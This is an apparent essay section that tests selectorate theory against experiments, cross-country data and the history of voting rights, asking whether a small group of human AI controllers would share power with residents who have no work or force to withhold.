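All these models rest on the assumption that leaders respond to the number of people they depend on. Researchers have tested it by paying volunteers to play small political games and by comparing governments across countries and decades. Nobody can test it on a society run by AI controllers, but the prediction that outsiders would get almost nothing would be less credible if rulers with small coalitions treated the public as well as other rulers do.

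### Leaders in the laboratory

Countries with small coalitions differ from other countries in many ways, so it's hard to know which difference matters. In a laboratory, an experimenter can change the rule for keeping office and leave everything else the same. *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2014) compared democratic and autocratic rules. Under the democratic rules, leaders invested more in public goods and earned less for themselves, and citizens were better off on average.

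Bausch (online 2015, print 2017) reported a second experiment in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory*. Leaders played a game between groups, divided the winnings within their own group and then stood for re-selection. Leaders who needed many supporters relied heavily on public goods, while leaders who needed only a few were more likely to give private goods to particular citizens.

Citizens who had backed a small-coalition leader received more private goods in later rounds than citizens who hadn't. Backing a large-coalition leader brought no such advantage. A place in a small coalition was therefore worth keeping, which is the loyalty mechanism of the selectorate model. Small-coalition leaders also increased their own earnings over time, and Bausch suggests that they narrowed their coalitions once they had consolidated power.

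Real governments show a similar trend. Melnick and colleagues tested their life-cycle model on cross-country data and found that the longer a leader stays in office, the more public goods and freedoms decline, while private rewards make up a growing share of what the leader provides. This effect is small compared with the difference between large and small coalitions.

Elected leaders can also behave better than the theory expects. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon divided participants, mostly students, into groups of nine. In each round, every participant received 100 tokens to keep or put into a common account. Each token in the common account paid 0.15 to every member, or 1.35 in total. Each person therefore earned the most by contributing nothing, even though the group as a whole earned the most when everyone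 contributed everything.

After five rounds of voluntary contributions, some groups began to elect a leader each round. The leader decided how much each member had to contribute and could treat members differently, and nobody could veto the decision.

| What the leader orders | Each contributor ends up with | Everyone else ends up with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | – | 100 | 900 |
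| All nine contribute everything | 135 | – | 1,215 |
| Everyone except the leader contributes everything | 120 | 220 | 1,180 |
| Four contribute everything, and the leader and four allies nothing | 60 | 160 | 1,040 |

A leader who cared only about money might have chosen the third row, or the fourth to secure re-election by five votes to four. Most groups instead reached full contributions. Voters knew how much each member had given in the voluntary rounds, and they elected generous people. When a leader gave nothing and made everyone else contribute, the others still earned more than if nobody had contributed, but the group almost always elected someone else in the next round. In some groups, however, a bare majority exploited the rest.

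In a second experiment, Hamman and colleagues let participants decide each round whether to put themselves under an elected leader. Few agreed when they couldn't talk to each other, and contributions fell towards zero. When they could exchange messages first, half the groups chose to have a leader and kept contributions close to the maximum. A hundred AI controllers could talk, so this is a mildly encouraging sign that they could accept a common authority. But the participants could opt out again in the next round, and none could seize other members' tokens by force.

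All nine members had tokens and votes. If four of them had neither, like outsiders in an AI-run society, and the other five contributed everything, all nine would end up with 75 tokens. Each of the five would have 25 fewer than if all five had kept theirs. Full contributions would leave the voters better off only if there were at least seven of them, because six would each get back only 0.90 tokens for every token they contributed. In the actual experiment, full contributions made everyone richer, so it doesn't show whether voters would elect a leader who made them poorer to help people who could give nothing back.

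The stakes were also tiny. Participants earned a dollar for every 200 tokens, so a leader who exploited the other eight gained about 43 cents more a round than if everyone had contributed fully, and each member of an exploiting majority gained about 12 cents more. Students playing for these amounts can show that people understand the incentives and that the rule for keeping office changes how they share money, but not how anyone would act if losing office meant prison or winning it meant control of an economy.

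### Coalition size or democracy?

The main cross-country evidence originally came from *The Logic of Political Survival*. The book had no direct count of W, the number of people each leader depended on, so it scored W using features of government. A country gets one point for a civilian government, one for a chief executive who didn't inherit office or win a rigged, unopposed election, one for open recruitment to that office, and one for a competitive party system. Dividing the total by four gives a score between 0 and 1. The book reported that countries with higher scores had more civil liberties, faster growth and healthier citizens, even after allowing for how democratic they were.

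Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in how the theorists had controlled for democracy. Countries with large coalitions are usually democratic in other ways too, and the scores for coalition size and democracy have a correlation of 0.8. The theorists controlled only for the part of each country's democracy score that coalition size could not explain. This procedure, called residualization, attributes everything the two scores share to coalition size, so the estimated effect of coalition size is exactly the same as if the theorists had ignored democracy altogether.

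They treated income in the same way. For national savings, the two errors add up as follows:

reported effect = corrected effect + (1.01 × −7.74) + (3.69 × 6.24)

In each pair of brackets, the first number is how much democracy or income rises from the smallest coalitions to the largest, and the second is the effect of democracy or income on savings. The theorists reported an effect of 12.64 for coalition size, but the corrected effect is −2.58. All of the apparent benefit came from countries with large coalitions being richer.

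| Outcome | Reported difference between largest and smallest coalitions | After Clarke and Stone's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Savings (percent of GDP) | 12.6 higher | 2.6 lower, but not clearly different from zero |
| Government spending (percent of GDP) | 2.3 higher | 4.5 lower |
| Life expectancy | About 13.5 years longer | Less than 3.5 years longer |

Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 such results. Twenty-eight were no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain them, and another five were significant in the opposite direction. The other 37 remained significant in the original direction, most with smaller effects, though a few became stronger, including those for trade, investment and the number of doctors. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70.

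The theorists replied the same year in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008). They accepted the criticism of residualization and ran new tests without that method. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other aspects of democracy did.

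These results differ because Clarke and Stone controlled for a country's whole democracy score, while Morrow and colleagues controlled only for the elements of democracy that were not already part of W. Competitive parties, for example, count towards both W and the democracy score, so the result depends on which of the two their effect is attributed to. Clarke and Stone were right about the original method. The reply shows that the features that make up W predict better government, but it can't show that they work through the number of people whose support a leader needs.

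This uncertainty matters for outsiders. The model predicts that outsiders in the invented society would gain if the rules made a leader win over fifty controllers instead of twenty, but they might gain very little if democracies treat people well mainly because of independent courts or a habit of tolerating opponents. Arena and Nicoletti (2014) also question the theory itself, arguing in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* that its core assumptions don't clearly predict more public goods under inclusive governments without some peculiar modelling choices.

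The evidence is weaker still on whether enlarging the selectorate alone would hurt outsiders. In the model, a leader spends less when the selectorate grows and the coalition stays the same size. In the data, governments with larger selectorates spent more, by 3.1 percent of GDP in the original analysis and 4.4 percent in the corrected one. But the measure of S takes only three values, and the correlation between W and W/S is 0.99. There are too few small-coalition countries with clearly different selectorate sizes for this to be a good test. The warning that gaining a vote could leave outsiders worse off therefore rests almost entirely on theory.

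### Better measures of who matters

To improve on a score with five possible values, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built a continuous one in *A new indicator of coalition size*. They used data from V-Dem, a project that asks country experts to rate political institutions. The new score averages four ratings: the independence of the body that runs elections, the independence of opposition parties, the barriers to forming parties, and whether succession runs through a family, the army or a single party. They compared it with eight common indicators of regime type, using 30 measures of government policy.

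This score is still based on institutions rather than a count of people. Suppose the hundred controllers kept an independent electoral commission, free opposition parties and an open succession, but twenty of them could use the security systems to ignore the result of an election. The country would score close to 1, although its leader needed the support of only twenty people. Historical dictatorships rarely look like this because rulers who ignored elections usually also interfered with the parties and the commission, but a ruler whom no election could threaten might see no need to interfere.

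In *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, Bormann and Hug measure the selectorate and the winning coalition as shares of the population. Their selectorate consists of all the ethnic groups that don't suffer political discrimination, and their winning coalition consists of the groups represented in government. This approach has the unusual merit of counting people outside the selectorate, but it treats every member of a favoured group as a supporter. If a dictator's ethnic group made up 60 percent of the population, all of them would belong to the coalition even if the dictator depended on only twenty generals.

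The most direct data come from asking experts which social groups keep a regime in power. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) reviews research that uses these data for 1789 to 2020. A group counts as a supporter only if losing its support would substantially raise the regime's chance of falling. This definition comes closer than the others to the theory's winning coalition. Under it, the outsiders in an AI-run society could never count as supporters, however many of them approved of the ruler.

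### Oil, aid and freedom

Oil and foreign aid are the closest real-world equivalents to revenue from AI. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used them in 2009 to test their model's prediction that small-coalition leaders who gain free resources will cut the freedoms that help people organise, but only when those leaders face a threat of revolt.

They built an index of these freedoms from four measures: a civil liberties rating, the number of radios per thousand people, the number of general strikes, and whether the government reported its tax revenue. Strikes stand in for freedom of assembly, and tax reporting for open government. To judge the threat of revolt, they compared the number of demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions in each country with the number five years earlier. They then looked at freedoms five years later.

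The data cover 108 countries from 1972 to 1994, with one observation per country per year. The table shows the estimated change in the index when oil exports or aid rise by 10 percent of GDP.

| | Threat of revolt rising (1,258 observations) | Threat of revolt falling (509 observations) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, smallest coalitions | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Aid, smallest coalitions | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Oil, largest coalitions | +0.01 | 0.00 |
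| Aid, largest coalitions | −0.02 | −0.09 |

Where the threat was rising and the coalition was as small as possible, the extra oil or aid cut later freedoms by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest change roughly enough to move a country from the middle of the ranking to just below it. In the largest coalitions, free resources had no significant effect, and both findings fit the model.

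The results fit the model much less well where the threat was falling. Oil and aid together no longer had a significant effect on freedoms, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith count in the model's favour. But the effect of oil alone was significant, and slightly larger than where the threat was rising. The combined effect was only a little smaller, and the estimate was much less precise because the sample was less than half the size. The difference between the two samples could easily be due to chance.

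A falling threat is also different from no threat. A country with ten riots five years ago and three this year counts as having declining unrest, but its ruler may still be frightened. Still, oil-rich rulers with small coalitions seem to have restricted freedoms even when unrest was declining. This weakens the suggestion, derived earlier from the model, that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow might tolerate newspapers and protest marches.

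General strikes appear in both indexes, which could distort the results. A wave of strikes raises a country's freedom score and also makes the country more likely to be grouped with those facing a rising threat, so freedom will seem to have fallen once the strikes end. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report similar results using the civil liberties rating alone, so strikes probably don't explain the whole pattern.

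The same article tests whether free resources affect coalition size, using data on 134 countries from 1962 to 1999. Where the threat was rising and the coalition was fairly small, extra oil exports worth 10 percent of GDP lowered the coalition score by an average of 0.02 over five years. One step on the scale is 0.25, so this is equivalent to about one country in twelve falling one step. Aid was associated with larger coalitions only where the coalition score was already above about 0.3. Where the threat was falling, neither oil nor aid had a significant effect on the coalition score, but both had significant effects on a standard democracy index.

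Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give Chad as an example of the damage that oil or aid can do. It changed its law in 2005 to allow the president a third term. Peru and Bulgaria faced similar threats without much oil or aid, and became more democratic.

### What leaders do when they fear a coup or a revolt

A leader who sees a revolt coming may prevent it, so counting actual revolts misses many relevant cases. In 2022, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tried to measure what leaders feared by estimating each country's yearly risks of revolution, coup and leader change. They based these estimates on the size of the coalition, recent protests, economic growth, and the leader's health and time in office. They then tested whether the estimated risks predicted changes in the coalition score over about three years. This test covers 7,269 observations from 162 countries and mainly compares each country with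 itself at other times.

A 10-percentage-point rise in the risk of revolution was associated with a coalition score 0.014 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the same rise in the risk of a coup with a score 0.037 lower. So leaders tended to liberalise when the public was the greater danger and to narrow their coalitions when insiders were, though both effects were small. When both risks were high, institutions changed a lot but in no predictable direction.

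The pattern also depends on the size of the existing coalition. Fear of revolution was associated with expansion in small and medium-sized coalitions, but made little difference in the largest. Fear of a coup led mainly to purges in medium-sized coalitions, which were also the least stable. A typical change over the period was about 0.09 at a coalition score of 0.4, compared with about 0.03 at 0.8.

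A higher risk of losing office went with much larger changes to institutions, but only among leaders who stayed in power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest that those who lost office had failed to respond to the danger. Actual revolutions had no consistent effect on the size of the coalition, because some led to more democracy and others to less.

Leaving aside lasting differences between countries, the estimates of risk explain less than 10 percent of the variation in coups, revolutions and changes of leader. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect this because leaders act to prevent predictable attempts to remove them. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because poor predictions count in its favour. Protests and a leader's time in office might also change institutions directly. If protesters persuaded a government to reform, for instance, the method would attribute the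 reform to fear.

Leaders' health provides a cleaner test because nobody chooses to fall ill. The study counts leaders as sick if they died of a chronic disease within the next five years. For a coalition score of 0.5, its estimates imply that sickness raised the yearly risk of a coup by about 6 percentage points and of a revolution by about 5. Robert Mugabe kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army and elite for 37 years while the economy collapsed, but lost it when his health declined and the army and elite feared that his wife would succeed him.

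In the smallest coalitions, the estimates are reversed, with sick leaders facing less risk of a coup or a revolution. That may be an artefact of fitting a simple curve to the data, since such curves often bend too far at the ends. Either way, the data don't support expecting a leader's illness to destabilise a very small group of controllers.

The theory also predicts that a sick leader will enlarge the coalition to find new supporters. The 2022 study doesn't estimate this directly, but its two steps can be combined. At a coalition score of 0.5, sickness raises the score by about 0.007 through a higher risk of revolution and lowers it by about 0.022 through a higher risk of a coup. A sick leader would therefore narrow the coalition slightly on average. This rough calculation ignores any other effect of illness, but it gives outsiders little reason to expect a leader's illness to help them.

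A more hopeful finding is that in countries with the smallest coalitions, an actual change of leader was associated with a rise of about 0.12 in the coalition score. Turnover may open up a very narrow regime, perhaps because a new leader needs more allies. But in all these countries a new leader could find useful allies among soldiers, workers and taxpayers, while a new leader of the AI controllers would find them only among other controllers.

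Research on whole regimes also suggests that rulers broaden their support with the public in mind. Kiflemariam and Knutsen report that regimes with larger support coalitions last longer, and that this also holds among autocracies. But a larger coalition reduces only the risk that a popular uprising will end the regime, not the risk of a military coup or a self-coup, in which a sitting leader seizes extra power. A ruler with nothing to fear from an uprising would not have this reason to include more people.

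Having a variety of supporters seems to help a regime survive for a different reason. The yearly chance that an otherwise average regime will break down falls from about 10 percent with one supporting group to less than 4 percent with ten or more. Kiflemariam and Knutsen explain that different groups bring different resources, such as money, weapons, organisation or ideas, so a single shock is less likely to bring the regime down. Outsiders who have none of these resources would add little beyond their numbers.

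### How far the evidence reaches

Residents in all these countries could still work, fight or revolt, but their power was often indirect. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith quote Edward Luttwak's 1968 argument that automatic weapons would cut down any mob, and that civilians on strike would run out of food and fuel well before the army did. Revolts therefore have little chance unless insiders at least stay neutral. In 2019, members of the ruling coalitions in Algeria and Sudan removed their rulers after weeks of mass protests.

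Insiders respond to protests partly because they depend on the people protesting. Generals need soldiers who will obey orders to act against a crowd, and a working economy to pay them. Controllers with automated farms and security forces would need neither. We can't infer what they would do from the cross-country estimates, because no government in the data was close to that position.

In the 2022 estimates, fear of revolution is the main pressure towards a larger coalition. Without that fear, leaders would still fear coups, but fear of coups made medium-sized coalitions smaller and had no clear effect on the smallest ones. This agrees with the model's prediction for controllers, although the estimates come from leaders who had to worry about both dangers at once.

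None of these tests examined rival factions that compete to bring in people who have no say. An experiment could do so fairly easily by adding spectators who start without tokens or votes to a game like that of Hamman and colleagues, and letting two candidates offer them tokens or votes. The closest evidence on real factions, which have more at stake than the few dollars in an experiment, comes from past decisions to extend the vote.

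## What the history of voting rights shows about outsiders without force

Governments have extended the right to vote several hundred times. Most of the men who gained it in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries could strike, riot or fight, so their cases can't show whether a ruling group would admit people who had no such power. Women are by far the largest group to have won the vote without being able to threaten a revolution. They are therefore the best historical comparison, though a loose one, for the residents of a society run by AI controllers.

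### Poorer men and the fear of revolution

The broadest statistical study is Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009). It covers 348 extensions of the vote, from the first representative institutions onwards, and leaves out countries such as the United States, where each state set its own rules. Przeworski separated extensions to poorer classes from extensions to women and looked for the conditions that made each kind more likely. He measured unrest by the number of strikes, demonstrations and riots in a country each year.

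In *Suffrage and Voting Secrecy in General Elections*, Przeworski (2010) summarises estimates showing that extensions of the vote to poorer classes were more likely when there was more unrest and when income per head was higher. Both results were significant at the 1 percent level. The size of the army and the prevalence of family farms made no clear difference. Extensions to women followed a different pattern, with parties treating the issue as a way to win elections.

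The data on unrest only cover the years after the First World War, when most men in western Europe could already vote. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied earlier reforms, using data on Europe from 1820 to 1938. They couldn't observe how frightened each government was, so they counted revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, because they reasoned that a revolution next door alarms rulers and encourages their opponents. One more event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote and with 75 percent higher odds of a major reform. For a country with a 5 percent chance of reform in a given year, that increase in the odds would raise the chance to about 8 percent.

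A revolution abroad might also change people's ideas about who deserves a vote, so reforms that seem to come from fear could come from a change of mind. Aidt and Jensen controlled for the spread of Enlightenment ideas, as well as for income, education, inequality and other possible causes. They estimate that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the result. So fear of revolt probably did cause many of these reforms.

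Their model also includes an option that matters a great deal for AI controllers, which is to put the revolt down. In the model repression always works, but it costs each member of the elite an amount σ. The elite prefers to extend the vote if

σ > [y(A) − y(D)]/(1 − δ)

Here y(A) is what a member of the elite receives each year without democracy, y(D) is what they would receive with it, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose democracy would cost each member 4 a year and δ is 0.9, so the total discounted loss is 40. The elite extends the vote if putting down a revolt would cost 50, but sends in troops if it would cost only 5. Automated security would make repression very cheap.

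Governments needed soldiers, which gave some men another kind of leverage, though the evidence for this is mixed. Aidt and Jensen find some sign that war led to reform, while Przeworski finds little or none. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues find in *Martial Origins of Democracy* that conscription made extensions of male suffrage more likely, but only in wartime, when the conscripts were under arms. If machines do the fighting, this leverage disappears too.

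Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, is more sceptical that rulers chose to share power at all. Treisman read historical accounts of every democratisation since 1800, 270 episodes under eight definitions, and judged which of five well-known explanations fitted each one.

| Why rulers might have chosen democracy | Share of cases that probably fit |
|---|---|
| To settle a long and inconclusive struggle | 16 percent |
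| To promise redistribution and so prevent a revolution | 5 percent |
| To win support against a rival party | 5 percent |
| To motivate people to fight in a war | 5 percent |
| To reduce patronage | 2 percent |
| At least one of these | 29 percent |

Mass unrest came before at least three quarters of the episodes, which agrees with the statistical studies. But often the protesters overthrew the old rulers, and new rulers brought in democracy. Treisman thinks that in about 74 percent of cases, rulers weakened their hold on power through their own mistakes. This figure is probably too high, since it's easy to find a mistake in the record of anyone who fell, and one person made nearly all the judgements.

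Still, the mistakes show why outsiders' strength mattered even when nobody planned a reform. In 1848 the French politician Adolphe Thiers begged King Louis-Philippe to add fifty or a hundred thousand voters to the electorate. The king refused and lost the throne. A ruler with automated security could refuse a similar request and stay in power.

The 5 percent of cases in which one party recruited voters against another come closest to factions bidding for outsiders. One was Britain's reform of 1884, which gave the vote to rural householders. Joseph Chamberlain, a member of the Liberal government, expected it to win the party the next election. But rural demonstrations had alarmed some members of parliament, and Treisman also counts the reform as a probable response to the threat of revolt. It's hard to find a case in which party rivalry led to the vote for poorer men who posed no danger.

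### Who gained from reform in Britain

Britain is the main historical example for the argument that part of an elite may want more voters for its own benefit. Lizzeri and Persico support this argument with figures on public spending. Poor relief fell from 2 percent of GDP in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century, whereas it should have risen if the elite had extended the vote to buy off the poor. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, filtered water and paved roads. Excluding the cost of wars, total public spending didn't grow relative to the economy.

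Some reformers described their aims in much the same terms. In 1822 Lord John Russell, a Whig politician who later became prime minister, compared how members of parliament from different boroughs had voted on projects he considered wasteful. Only one in 20 members from the smallest boroughs had opposed them, compared with 66 of 113 from the largest. Russell was campaigning for reform and chose the projects himself, so this is hardly neutral evidence, but it shows that a leading reformer thought a larger electorate would produce more careful government.

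The fall in poor relief is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reform of 1832 gave the vote mainly to the middle class, and nobody would expect middle-class voters to raise payments to the poor. A government that feared a revolt might still have given them the vote to keep them from siding with the poor. Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried the reform, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." According to Treisman, Belgium's government gave the vote to part of the middle class in 1848 to separate it from the radicals.

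Urban growth may also have increased local spending. The share of people in England and Wales living in towns of more than 20,000 rose from 17 percent in 1801 to 61 percent in 1911, and crowded cities needed drains regardless of who could vote. Lizzeri and Persico reply that the old town councils, many of which chose their own members, had spent their money on feasts and cheap leases for friends, and would not have built the drains. That seems right for the worst councils, but the effects of new voters and urban growth can't be separated using national totals.

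Poorer people also benefited from changes in the law, not only from public spending. After the reform of 1867 gave the vote to many urban workers, parliament recognised trade unions and legalised strikes, which probably raised wages. Lizzeri and Persico accept this. Historians disagree about how real the danger of revolution was. Chartism, the largest protest movement of the century, collapsed after a failed demonstration in London in April 1848.

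British history also suggests that slightly enlarging the electorate could hurt the residents who remain outside it. While parliament was extending the vote in parliamentary and town council elections, it was restricting who could vote on poor relief. In many parishes, crowds of poor people had been able to attend the meetings that set the level of relief. Acts of 1818–19 and 1834 gave rich property owners up to six votes each and required two thirds of owners to approve any large tax rise. People who received relief could not vote in parliamentary or municipal elections until 1917. If controllers admitted a few dozen outsiders who were hard to bribe, those new voters might get the public goods they shared with the controllers and then vote against paying for anyone else.

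### Why parties gave women the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson don't apply their theory of revolt to women. Braun and Kvasnicka (2010), in *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, write that women never won the vote by force or the threat of force. That is slightly too strong, since militants in Britain smashed windows and burned buildings before 1914. But no government thought women were about to overthrow it.

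Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, sorts the countries that gave women the vote into four groups.

| Route | What happened | Share of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Women gained the vote after at least some men had it | 44 percent |
| Imposed | A colonial power or a foreign occupier decreed it | 28 percent |
| Universal | All men and women gained it together | 15 percent |
| Hybrid | Some men voted early, and a later constitution, often after a dictatorship, included everyone | 14 percent |

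Teele argues that in the gradual group, women gained the vote when a party that feared losing expected them to support it. This explains some sudden changes of mind. Quebec's legislature had repeatedly refused to let women vote before the Liberals took up the cause around 1939, hoping that women's votes would help them. It also explains why conservatives often supported reform, as in Chile, where they expected devout women to vote for them. Across 32 countries, the governments in office when women gained the vote were split almost evenly between left, centre and right.

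That even split is good evidence that ideology didn't decide the matter, but it doesn't prove that electoral competition did. Braun and Kvasnicka doubt that it could have, because women belonged to every class, religion and party, so no group of men stood to gain much from their votes. But even a small difference between men's and women's preferences can decide a close election. Suppose 49 of 100 male voters support a party, and 53 of 100 women are expected to support it. The party would lose an election among men by two votes, but win one that included women by 102 to 98.

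Parties also tried to limit the risk. At first, Norway gave the vote only to women with property, in 1907, and the United Kingdom only to older and wealthier women, in 1918. Teele thinks conservative parties demanded such conditions so that the new voters would be likely to support them. Some governments let women vote in local elections first, which gave politicians a chance to see how women voted.

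In this account, women's own organisations mattered because they told politicians what women wanted and could bring women to the polls. They weren't always necessary. Turkey gave women the vote without a mass movement, and Wyoming and Utah, the first American territories to do so, had hardly any campaigners. But a party can't appeal to voters if it can't guess their views, and a campaign is one of the few ways people without votes can make their views known.

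In more than a quarter of countries, a foreign government imposed the decision to extend the vote, a possibility that the models of rival factions leave out. Outsiders in a society run by AI controllers might likewise get the vote because a stronger state insisted on it, perhaps as a condition of peace or trade. That state would need its own reasons to care about the outsiders, and they would depend on it to keep up the pressure.

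### Where women were few, they voted sooner

Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, and by 1914 twelve other American states and territories had done the same, ten of them in the West. Braun and Kvasnicka think the main reason was that the West had so few women. In 1870 the average western jurisdiction had 330 men aged 15 to 49 for every 100 women of that age, compared with 126 in the Midwest, 95 in the Northeast and 93 in the South. If voters split by sex after women got the vote, men would still win in Wyoming but might lose in Massachusetts.

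They tested this on 48 states and territories from 1866 to 1919, estimating how the yearly rate of adopting women's suffrage varied with the ratio of men to women. When they controlled only for the period, each additional man per hundred women was associated with a rate 0.6 percent higher. With all their controls, the figure was nearly 4 percent. In 1910 the West still had 38 more men per hundred women than the Midwest. A gap of that size implies a rate about a quarter higher under the first estimate and about four times as high under the second.

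The larger estimate is somewhat uncertain because only 29 places adopted women's suffrage in these years and the fullest model uses about twenty explanatory variables. But the effect had the same direction in every version, including one that used only the 1866 ratios to predict which states would adopt women's suffrage before the national amendment of 1920. New Mexico also fits, since it had nearly as many women as men and was the last place in the West to let women vote.

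Scarcity may have helped women in other ways. Some western legislators hoped that the vote would attract female settlers, and women with many suitors could ask more of the man they married. Neither reason would apply to AI controllers, but the concern about being outvoted would apply much more strongly. Women's suffrage at most roughly doubled an electorate, and the old parties usually kept competing for its votes. In the invented society with a hundred controllers and a million residents, full suffrage would multiply the number of voters by ten thousand. A faction that extended the vote to gain a small lead over its rival would leave the controllers' own votes with practically no influence.

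Braun and Kvasnicka suggest that any group finds it easier to share power with a small group than with a large one. If so, controllers who wanted outsiders' votes would probably admit a few dozen outsiders, or let the outsiders elect a delegate or two. The other residents would gain only if those few shared their interests and kept the others in mind.

### Votes that meant little or didn't last

Elites have often granted votes they expected to be harmless. When Spain's parliament debated universal male suffrage in 1889, one speaker assured it that nothing would change, because the Crown would keep all its powers. In nineteenth-century Brazil, inflation had made the income requirement so low that almost any free man could meet it. Przeworski quotes a historian's explanation of why free black Brazilians could vote: "Their vote was allowed because the results could be manipulated."

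The selectorate model predicts that leaders will like this combination of many voters and few essential supporters. These cases show that some elites were comfortable with it, though they don't show that the new voters ended up worse off than before.

Open voting helped landlords and employers control election results because they could see how their dependants voted. Przeworski found that sitting leaders or their chosen successors won 92 percent of elections with public voting and 76 percent of those with secret voting. After adjusting for income, electorate size and some other differences, secrecy lowered their chance of winning by 13 percentage points. Outsiders who relied on a faction of controllers for food and housing would need a ballot that was secret even from the faction's AI systems, which might be hard to arrange.

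Groups without force have also lost the vote. In New Jersey, widows with enough property could vote for a time after independence, until the state restricted voting to men. According to *Bringing Politics Back In*, 3 of the 13 American states constitutionally barred people of colour from voting in 1790, and 20 of the 26 states did by 1840. In the same period, states were expanding the electorate by dropping property requirements for white men, even as they excluded a group that was too weak to resist.

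In the Ottoman Empire, the reformer Midhat Pasha helped bring in a constitution and a parliament in 1876, after complaining that officials bought their posts and the palace wasted the country's money. Treisman considers this one of the few clear examples of an elite seeking wider representation to reduce patronage. The following year the sultan banished Midhat, dissolved the parliament and suspended the constitution.

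Women's suffrage lasted much better. None of the American states and territories that adopted it after 1866 later chose to repeal it. Congress took the vote from women in Utah in 1887, as part of its campaign against polygamy, and a court struck down the law in Washington Territory, but both places later restored it. Women who already had the vote were probably safe because there were enough of them to punish any party that tried to remove it. Free black voters were too few in most states for a party to lose much by excluding them. A million outsiders would be numerous enough, but that would protect them only while a party that lost an election actually had to leave office.

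### What women had that outsiders would lack

Women had no army, but men depended on their paid and unpaid work. Braun and Kvasnicka found that states adopted women's suffrage sooner where more girls went to school and, less certainly, where more women had jobs. An extra percentage point of girls in school was associated with an adoption rate about 13 percent higher. Women's usefulness can't have been the whole explanation, because the western states, which adopted suffrage early, had relatively few women in paid work. Around 1900, fewer than 3 percent of adult women in Germany, Denmark, France and Sweden had non-manual jobs. Still, the findings suggest that even people who pose no threat gain something from being useful, and outsiders would lose that advantage if AI systems did all the work.

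Most male voters also lived with women who couldn't vote. A man might want his daughter to have rights even if he doubted that other men's daughters should have them. Controllers would have families too, and might well admit them. If each of the hundred controllers got the vote for ten relatives, a thousand people would join the electorate and 998,900 would still be outside it.

Acemoglu and Robinson leave women out of their theory partly because women belonged to every class, so their votes were unlikely to move much wealth from one class to another. Outsiders in an AI-run society, by contrast, would nearly all be poorer than nearly all the controllers and would have an obvious interest in taxing them. Discouragingly for such outsiders, Engerman and Sokoloff found that places with greater inequality generally let a smaller share of people vote and extended the vote later, even within the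 United States.

The most important difference is that women joined elections that were already binding. Male voters, soldiers, officials and rival parties enforced the results, so women didn't have to. Many elites have admitted people who couldn't threaten them when elite factions were competing closely for votes and other people already enforced the results.

Controllers could reproduce this situation only by enforcing elections against each other. Something like it happened in Chile in 1988, when the dictator Augusto Pinochet held a referendum on staying in power and lost. Other members of the ruling junta later said that Pinochet demanded a state of emergency. They blamed him for the crisis and refused. Their refusal mattered because they commanded forces of their own. But they also had to live in a country where most voters had just rejected the regime and could have gone on strike the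 next day.

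## What AI researchers argue and forecast about a narrow ruling group

Pinochet's colleagues ruled over voters who could refuse to work. Every result so far about a society ruled by AI controllers assumes that such a refusal wouldn't be a problem for them, and several researchers think this could come true. No government has ever needed as few people as this hypothetical one, so the researchers reason mostly from what rulers have needed people for until now.

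### What rulers might stop needing

Workers' pay has made up about 60 percent of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that companies do roughly what ordinary people want because those people earn the wages and spend them. Citizens influence governments deliberately by voting, but also without trying, because governments depend on their work and taxes. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep representing its citizens.

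In this account, people who lose one kind of influence find it harder to defend the others. Owners of AI companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, while people who had lost their wages would have less to spend on resisting.

Carvalho is more concerned with what elites would do once they no longer needed everyone else. They would gain by undoing twentieth-century reforms such as public education, and would have no incentive to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. In the worst case, they would come to see no reason for the rest of the population to exist. Carvalho's closest precedent is colonialism's effect on indigenous societies, but a footnote gives a milder one. After 1868, Japan's samurai found that their skill with swords counted for little against conscripted peasants with rifles. The samurai had been a privileged class,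 so controllers might take this as a warning too.

Part of Carvalho's argument requires a few AI companies to hold off their competitors, but mutual dependence could be lost even if they failed to. If ten thousand people owned the machines instead of a hundred, residents without machines would still have no work to withhold. Under selectorate theory, however, those residents might be much better off, provided that a leader had to satisfy several thousand of the owners, because a coalition that large would want public goods.

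von Knebel reviews explanations for the rise of democracy and gives little weight to elites' fear of armed citizens. Libyans owned about 15 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but they still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. On this view, elites mainly shared power because they needed soldiers, taxes and educated workers. Aidt and Jensen's study of European reforms suggests that fear of revolution mattered more than that. For outsiders in an AI-run society the disagreement makes no difference, since they could neither revolt nor be useful.

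In the same review, von Knebel also asks why democracies have lasted. They have tended to win wars, and von Knebel cites an estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20 percent. AI could remove these advantages by giving dictators productive economies, strong armies and better information. Residents outside the selectorate might then lose a possible source of foreign help, because fewer powerful states would have an interest in insisting that they get the vote.

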